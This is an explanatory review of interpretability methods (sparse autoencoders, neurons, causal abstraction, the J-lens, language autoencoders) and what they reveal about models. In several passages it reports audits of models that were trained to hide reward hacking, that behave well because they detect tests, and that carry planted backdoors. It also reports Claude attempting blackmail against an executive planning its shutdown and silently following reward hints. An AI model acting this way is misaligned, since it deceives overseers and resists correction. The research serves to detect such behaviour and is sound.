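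The latents may also have had poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced labels written by language models with tags that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. They treated each latent as predicting a tag when it fired on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored each pair of latent and tag by how many of the latent's predictions were correct and how many of the tagged posts it found. For steering, they kept the 50 best pairs and chose a separate strength for each latent, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all latents.

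In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the relabelled latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting. Choosing latents by their effect on the output, using the measure from Arad and colleagues, made only a modest difference. So in this experiment, a latent that closely matched a concept in text usually also promoted that concept in the output. This is better evidence for latents than a good description score, because the matching procedure doesn't guarantee the effect.

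The comparison with LoRA is less convincing. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because the concepts were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that the gap between latents and prompting mostly closed on the concept rating alone, which simpler labels do not fully explain. But they started with all the latents and tags and kept the pairs that matched best, while the LoRA figure was measured on the benchmark's own concepts. People who want to steer a model usually start with a concept and need a latent for it. The experiment shows that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, but not that it will contain one for the concept they have in mind.

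Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

### Finding what nobody has labelled

The probing and steering tests all start with a known concept. If we have labelled examples of harmful requests, we can train a probe for exactly that concept, so the tests compare a general-purpose dictionary with a specialized tool. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. A probe can't find a problem that nobody has thought to label, but researchers can look for one in a dictionary's list of candidates.

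In one test, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using SAE latents, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it. Latents can therefore contribute to a successful audit, but the test does not show how well the teams would have done with the training data and without the latents.

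In 2025, OpenAI used SAE latents to investigate why a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, can start to misbehave on unrelated questions. Its researchers looked for the latents whose activity had increased most after this training. One of them, which they called a "toxic persona" latent, had an especially strong effect. Activating it in the original model caused similar misbehaviour, and suppressing it in the retrained models reduced the problem. The researchers did not have to guess in advance that the narrow training would affect a direction associated with toxic characters.

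Developers have also used latents to assess models before release. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic looked for latents that had become more active during training and found some that responded to fake or suspicious situations. Suppressing representations of this kind made the model behave worse in some tests, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it detected that the tests were artificial. In June 2026, Anthropic published work on a new kind of SAE that averages over a whole conversation turn, and still called SAEs "a valuable tool".

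These are the most useful results that dictionaries have produced, but most of them lack the kind of comparison with simpler methods that changed the conclusions about probes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) demonstrates a simple alternative for models with narrow extra training. Researchers subtract the model's activations before the training from those after it, using only the first few tokens of random text. Adding the average difference to the activations while the model writes makes it produce text similar to the training data, which reveals the subject of the training without a dictionary. This may work less well after broad training, because a single average would mix many changes together. A dictionary could separate them, but researchers need to test whether it does so better than simpler methods.

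Newer tools also compete with dictionaries at discovery. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used these descriptions in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed without seeing the misaligned model's training data.

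### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Researchers can use neurons to look for unknown problems without training anything. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on detection, steering and auditing in open models. They treat a neuron as a steering vector that the model itself switches on in certain contexts, so researchers can use its activation as a detector and its output weights for steering.

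Shone and Dunlap chose neurons from three kinds of evidence: the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and the words that their output weights promoted. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, without labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search or a search for similar text, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

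To audit retrained models, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Some of the retrained models had hidden flaws that other researchers had planted, including backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Others had the kind of broad misbehaviour that OpenAI had traced to persona latents. The comparison helped an auditor find the new behaviours and identified neurons behind them. The retraining seemed to reuse the neurons' existing functions, which makes it easier to carry over their descriptions from the original model.

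They applied the same approach to unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They examined models that had been trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge and did worse on questions about it. For most of the methods tested, they found evidence in the neurons that the training had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, through a mechanism similar to a backdoor. Someone might be able to recover hidden knowledge, and a lower test score alone would not reveal that risk.

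These results weaken the argument that people need dictionaries for practical work, especially since a dictionary has to be trained for each layer of each model. But the results don't show that neurons are the model's true variables, because steering with a neuron or a latent can work for many reasons.

### The unit, the method or the baseline?

The strongest negative results support part of the feature hypothesis. An ordinary probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly by reading one direction, so the information was available in the form that the linear representation hypothesis predicts. But the attempt to recover it from a few entries in a dictionary failed. Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons. The model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, only many related concepts that the probe combines. The dictionary may also lack some of those concepts or have learned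 them badly.

Only the second kind of explanation attributes the poor results to the training method, and independent evidence supports it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports tests of four types of SAE on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. If SAEs can miss most features in data built entirely from features, their poor results on a practical task don't show that a language model has no features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* likewise limits its conclusion to current SAEs and leaves open that a future version could be useful.

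If a dictionary's failures don't count against features because the dictionary is inaccurate, its successes are also weaker evidence for features. A few accurate latents would be enough to explain the persona result and the relabelled steering vectors, even if the rest of the dictionary matched nothing in the model.

The choice of baseline also determines what a comparison can show. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually beat both Shone and Dunlap's neurons and SAE latents, so the fact that they beat latents is not a reason to prefer neurons to features. To compare the two units, researchers would have to choose latents and neurons using the same kinds of evidence, including the same labelled examples if they use any, and test them on concepts picked beforehand. Even then, one unit might do better only because it is easier to search.

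## Does understanding need one right unit?

People who compare latents, neurons and weight components tend to assume that a network has one correct set of parts and that a good explanation must name them. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind questioned this assumption in 2024, while working on SAEs. Smith separated the strong feature hypothesis, which says that all of a network's computation operates on directions, from the claim, often made alongside it, that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. A complete catalogue of features would explain a network only if both claims were true.

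### A list of concepts is not an algorithm

A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions. The counter has a simple job, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network stored such a counter along one direction, people would probably need to understand the loop before they could recognize the counter from the passages that activate it.

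We can label a feature well and still not know how the network reaches its conclusion. For example, if we learn that a network recognizes Arabic with an Arabic feature, we still don't know whether it only checks for Arabic letters or also uses grammar.

Smith's deeper argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who criticized the idea that a system can use knowledge only if it stores that knowledge explicitly, as a spreadsheet stores a number in a cell. If a chess player chooses a move by consulting a mental picture of the board, we still have to explain how the player gets from the picture to the move, which is nearly the same problem. Eventually we must describe a process that follows rules without looking them up, which Dennett calls tacit representation. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero explicitly represents its estimate of how good a position is and the move it chooses, but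 it may prefer that move because of a long search through possible continuations. In that case, the reasons for its choice exist only in the search as a whole.

The plan to make models safe by listing their features has a serious problem, because a model could pursue a harmful goal through many separate habits, and a search of its features would not find the goal. Bacteria likewise behave as if they were trying to reproduce, without representing reproduction as a goal.

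The argument is weaker as evidence against the view that a model's variables are directions. A network's weights can carry out a rule that no feature represents. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit, for example, latents stand for cases like "6 plus 9", and the connections between them do the adding. But all of a model's variables could still be directions, even if its knowledge of how to use them is tacit.

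Several people who replied to Smith asked how anyone could test the strong hypothesis. One pointed out that current methods can't distinguish a network that doesn't compute with directions from one whose directions people can't understand. Smith answered that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it had a clear function but didn't fit the hypothesis, and cited Engels and colleagues' circles as evidence against the idea that features are one-dimensional. Smith conceded that a vaguer definition of a feature could rescue the hypothesis.

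Another reader suggested that MLP layers are already counterexamples because they are nonlinear. Smith agreed that this is the most straightforward interpretation. An alternative interpretation, based on the toy models, is that networks approximately manipulate directions and everything else acts like noise. Smith thought the field had accepted it too easily. A third reader argued that we should expect directions because a network making a yes-or-no decision has one direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two answers. Smith considered this an empirical matter and thought the best reason to believe in directions was the many robust examples people had found.

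Smith later reviewed the essay and wrote that it was too tentative. Smith now thinks the regress was always fatal to versions of the hypothesis in which features are understandable. Smith also doubts the version in which directions are a network's main format, whatever they mean, but finds it more defensible.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can use causal abstraction to test an explanation of a network without first agreeing on a basic unit. They propose an algorithm, match each of its variables to some part of the network's activity, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

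Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z. Algorithm A first computes S = x + y and then adds z. Algorithm B first computes T = y + z and then adds x. They always give the same answer, so ordinary testing can't separate them. To test algorithm A, we can swap S between two inputs:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on (4, 5, 7), which gives 16.
2. In algorithm A, replace the first run's S with the second run's, which is 9. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.
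3. In the network, take the activity matched to S in the second run and insert it into the first.
4. Check whether the network also outputs 12.

The equivalent test for algorithm B swaps in T = 12, so the predicted output is 1 + 12 = 13. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. The activity matched to S could be that of a neuron, along a direction or across a whole layer.

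However, the mapping itself can perform some of the algorithm's steps. A network might store x, y and z in three separate units and add all three at the output. We can describe its activity with the coordinates x + y, y and z. If we set the first coordinate to 9 and keep y = 2 and z = 3, we change x to 7, so the network outputs 12. It passes the test for algorithm A although it never adds x and y first. With the coordinates x, y + z and z, it passes the test for algorithm B too.

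These mappings are linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm that agrees with it on ordinary inputs. The theorem therefore concerns the steps between input and output. The assumptions include that different inputs always produce different activations and that some activation leads to each possible output. A complicated enough mapping can then act as a lookup table that identifies the input, computes the algorithm's variable itself, and selects an activation that produces the required output.

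Experiments confirm this can happen in practice. On the task of choosing between names like Mary and John, nonlinear mappings reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

Researchers can rule out lookup tables by allowing only linear mappings, but they may then miss variables that a network stores in another way, as in the onion representation. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. So causal abstraction requires an assumption about how networks encode information, even though it doesn't require atoms. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler mappings became sufficient for perfect accuracy as the Pythia models trained. This suggests that a match is more informative if it needs a much simpler mapping in a trained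 network than in a random one.

### Choosing a level of explanation

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a pragmatic approach in which the choice of unit depends on the task. They recommend picking a task on which researchers can measure progress and trying simple methods before complicated ones. A single direction may be enough to monitor for harmful requests, while a sentence may be a better unit for following a long solution. The approach works best when researchers can check the answer, and is less useful for ruling out behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

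Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubted in 2025 that explanations of AI models built up from small parts would ever succeed. They regard the models as complex systems, in which so many parts interact that a full account may be too long for a person to grasp. They prefer to work from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

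Bushnaq's example of temperature is a good precedent for this view, but smaller parts can still be useful when a high-level description succeeds. For example, Lindsey and colleagues correctly predicted how replacing one addition latent would change the year of publication a model gave for a journal. A direction for honesty needs the same checks as a latent, since it might track wording or work through an unintended route.

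Some philosophers use the mechanisms that researchers have found to ask whether models themselves understand anything. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three kinds:

- Conceptual understanding: a feature connects the many forms in which one thing appears, such as descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.
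- State-of-the-world understanding: the model connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding: a compact circuit replaces many memorized facts.

Grokking illustrates the shift to the third kind of understanding. A network that has only memorized its training examples suddenly starts to solve new ones after much more training, and its internal complexity usually falls at the same time. Higher kinds don't replace simpler mechanisms, so a model may use a general circuit for one question and a memorized phrase for another.

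Beckmann and Queloz count a feature as a concept only if it correlates with something and the model uses it to succeed at relevant tasks. They describe features as directions, but most of their account doesn't depend on this. A group of neurons or a curve could also connect different descriptions of the same thing.

### The J-lens

Some tools translate activations into words without first identifying units. The simplest is the logit lens, which takes the residual stream from an intermediate layer and applies the matrix that the model normally uses at the end to score output tokens. It works well in late layers but often produces nonsense in earlier ones, where the model encodes information differently.

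In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). It works as follows:

1. Calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ would change the final layer, at the same token position and every later one. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian.
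2. Average the Jacobians over many positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, J_ℓ.
3. To read an activation h, multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result and apply the output matrix W_U:

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)

The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging removes effects that depend on one context. If a direction raises the score of "Paris" by 5 in one prompt and lowers it by 5 in another, its average effect is zero, while a direction that raises the score by 1 in both prompts has an average effect of 1.

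*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, applies both lenses to a 34-layer Gemma model given the text "the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" is the top word in the J-lens in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appears in the logit lens only after layer 26. To test whether a model uses such a word, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

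The J-lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and together these directions may span the whole residual stream. *J-Space* therefore defines the J-space as all the activations that a few of them, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. The J-space is supposed to hold the concepts that the model can report and reason with at a given moment. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, which *J-Space* notes is not the same as 10% of the dimensions or of the information.

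The team tested whether this small part matters more than the rest. They built vectors for concepts without using the J-lens, split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped the parts separately. In one test, the model reported an item it had been asked to think of. In the other, it answered a two-step question:

| What the team swapped | New item among the top five outputs | New conclusion as the top answer |
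|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance in the first test and about 10% to 15% in the second. The first result is less surprising, because the method selects directions by their effect on words. Part of the gap may also be because the remainder includes directions that later layers don't use. But the second result shows that directions chosen for their connection to words also carry unspoken reasoning steps.

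Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. When the team gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, but still continued the passage in Spanish. When Claude had to break lines at a consistent width, no character counts appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the J-space had no effect. When the team asked for the count, it appeared, and swapping it changed the answer. Earlier work found that the model stores this count along a curve. The model seems to encode the same quantity in different ways for different purposes, which is a good reason to doubt that one kind of unit will suit every explanation.

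Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, across enough layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice answers. Performance on maths problems fell much less if the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then store intermediate results in the text.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the small part of brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see strong evidence that information in the J-space is widely available within the model, as their theory of conscious access requires. They also point out large differences between the model and brains. Gurnee and colleagues take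 no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

### An outside review

Anthropic invited Nanda to review the work publicly. Nanda found strong evidence that models have a kind of working memory, in which many parts of the network read and write intermediate results in a consistent format, but considers the J-lens only a rough approximation of this memory. For example, a model that splits the number 22 into two tokens may still have a direction for 22, which the J-lens would miss.

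Nanda also considered a simpler explanation for the two-step results. The directions for "France" and "Paris" might overlap, so that swapping France for China would also swap Paris for Beijing. If so, swapping the country and swapping the answer should work at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept, such as the country, took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. Nanda found this convincing, although in some prompts on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well.

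Nanda and two junior researchers reproduced several of the findings using a J-lens averaged over only 25 prompts. They also found that Chinese tokens for phrases like "what does it mean" appeared in the readout when the model read ambiguous sentences. Suppressing these tokens' directions made the model worse at working out the context. If this preliminary result holds up, the J-lens sometimes reveals which procedure a model is about to use. But it usually shows only the variables, so it doesn't resolve Smith's complaint that a list of concepts is not an algorithm. Gurnee and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them.

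Nanda was less convinced by an experiment on blackmail. In a test scenario, Claude learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Removing J-lens directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The team concluded that Claude had behaved well partly because it recognized the test. But the edit also makes the model less likely to write those words in its reasoning, which could change what it does next.

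Nanda expects the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. An independent test on a smaller Qwen model fits this view. The J-lens scored 0.746 at detecting whether the model had silently followed a hint, and a method that only analysed word frequencies scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance. The J-lens could also miss harmful behaviour that has become automatic, since automatic tasks can bypass the J-space.

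### Descriptions in ordinary language

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the J-lens's single words with free text. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. Another copy, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

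Some early runs produced garbled text, so the team now starts by training both copies on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. The team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases. The descriptions explain about 30% to 40% of the variance after this first stage and 60% to 80% after the second.

The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true. The two copies could develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that people can't see. To check for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the descriptions seem to carry most of the information in their ordinary meaning.

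A bigger problem is that the descriptions often contain made-up details about the text, and further training did not make this less frequent. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Statements about general themes were more reliable than those about specific details, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true statements hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements.

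These checks cover claims about the text, which people can read. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify, so the team edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into steering vectors. In one test, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer, so this is better evidence than steering towards a word that appears in the description. However, the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

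The verbalizer may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and nobody can trace a sentence in its description to a particular part of the activation. The team therefore uses other methods to confirm what the descriptions suggest. In one case, a calculation tool gave Claude the wrong answer, 492, and Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool. To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph from dictionary latents. It showed that Claude had relied more on its earlier answer than on the tool's result.
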